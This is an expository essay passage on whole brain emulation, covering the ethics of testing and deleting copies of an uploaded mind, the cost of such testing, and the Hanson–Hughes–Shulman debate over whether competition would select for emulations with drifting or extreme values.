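A mind testing itself has a better defence than Emma's makers, because it can agree to the tests before making the copies, and every copy will remember agreeing. How far that agreement excuses the tests depends partly on what a copy loses when it stops. Hanson thought some people would see stopping a copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Philosophers disagree about the related question of whether a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. In a 2009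 survey that Shulman cites, just over a third leaned towards survival and slightly fewer towards death.

Deleting a test copy after ten minutes may well be like forgetting a party, but a copy that has run for a year has had a year of its own experiences and perhaps made a new friend. This makes long trials, which are best at catching slow changes, the hardest to justify. An edited copy might also withdraw its consent to being deleted, and it would be sincere if the rewrite had made it value its life more. The mind could pause such copies instead of deleting them and promise to run them again later, but if it made many rewrites, it would soon have made that promise to a great many copies.

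### Whether careful emulations would last

Testing is expensive as well. Suppose a rewrite cuts running costs by 1 percent, and each of 1,000 situations takes an hour of computing on each version. The tests use 2,000 hours, and the mind has to run for 200,000 hours, or about 23 years, to earn them back. A rival that skipped them would have the saving at once. (A family of 1,000 near-identical copies could share the results and recover the cost in just over eight days, so large families could afford to be more careful.)

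Shulman warns that if some alterations make emulations more productive but also more likely to go mad or change their values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt them. Jaan Tallinn asked at a 2019 workshop whether an emulation might gain some advantage by sacrificing part of its humanity (summarised in Wiley, 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*).

Hanson described a kind of selection that can happen without anyone's values changing. A copy inherits its original's values almost exactly, far more reliably than a child inherits its parents' values. As copying drives wages down, uploads willing to work for less can keep copying themselves after others have stopped. Soon most uploads are copies of the few people who accepted the hardest lives.

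If 99 percent of emulations are careful and their numbers grow by 50 percent a year, while the other 1 percent are careless and grow by 60 percent, the careless ones will be in the majority after about 71 years. Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If the same growth took a month instead of a year, the careless emulations would reach a majority in about six years. The population's values would then have changed even if every careful emulation had kept its own values perfectly.

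Hanson expected this process to favour uploads that earned the highest long-term return on their investments, including investments in new copies. These uploads would spend little on luxuries and would not mind losing a copy that ran out of money. They would seldom raise children, who cost far more than a copy of a trained adult. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values.

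The bioethicist James Hughes objected that a society can decide what it selects for. In Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, Hughes proposed limits on copying and a law requiring uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their computing on unpaid activities of their own. Hanson replied that he had analysed a world with little regulation because it was the simplest starting point, and had not recommended it. But he thought only severe limits on copying could prevent selection, and that stricter rules would give people stronger reasons to evade them. Apart from whether such limits would work, he thought it would be a real loss if they prevented vast numbers of lives worth living.

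Hughes seems right that laws could change the outcome, since Hanson's argument depends on copying being cheap and legal. But a country with such laws might fall behind one without them, so Shulman thinks emulations would need worldwide coordination. His joint inspection teams might make that possible, though he shares Salamon's worry about tyrants.

Competition might also reward careful testing. Copies with stable, well-tested motives could trust one another without relying on courts, and Hanson thought large families of standardised workers would find it easier to build a reputation. An employer might pay more for a mind that was sure to be just as honest next year. Selection would then favour minds whose values last, whatever those values were. But the workers Shulman describes stay loyal because they agree to be deleted before they have time to change.
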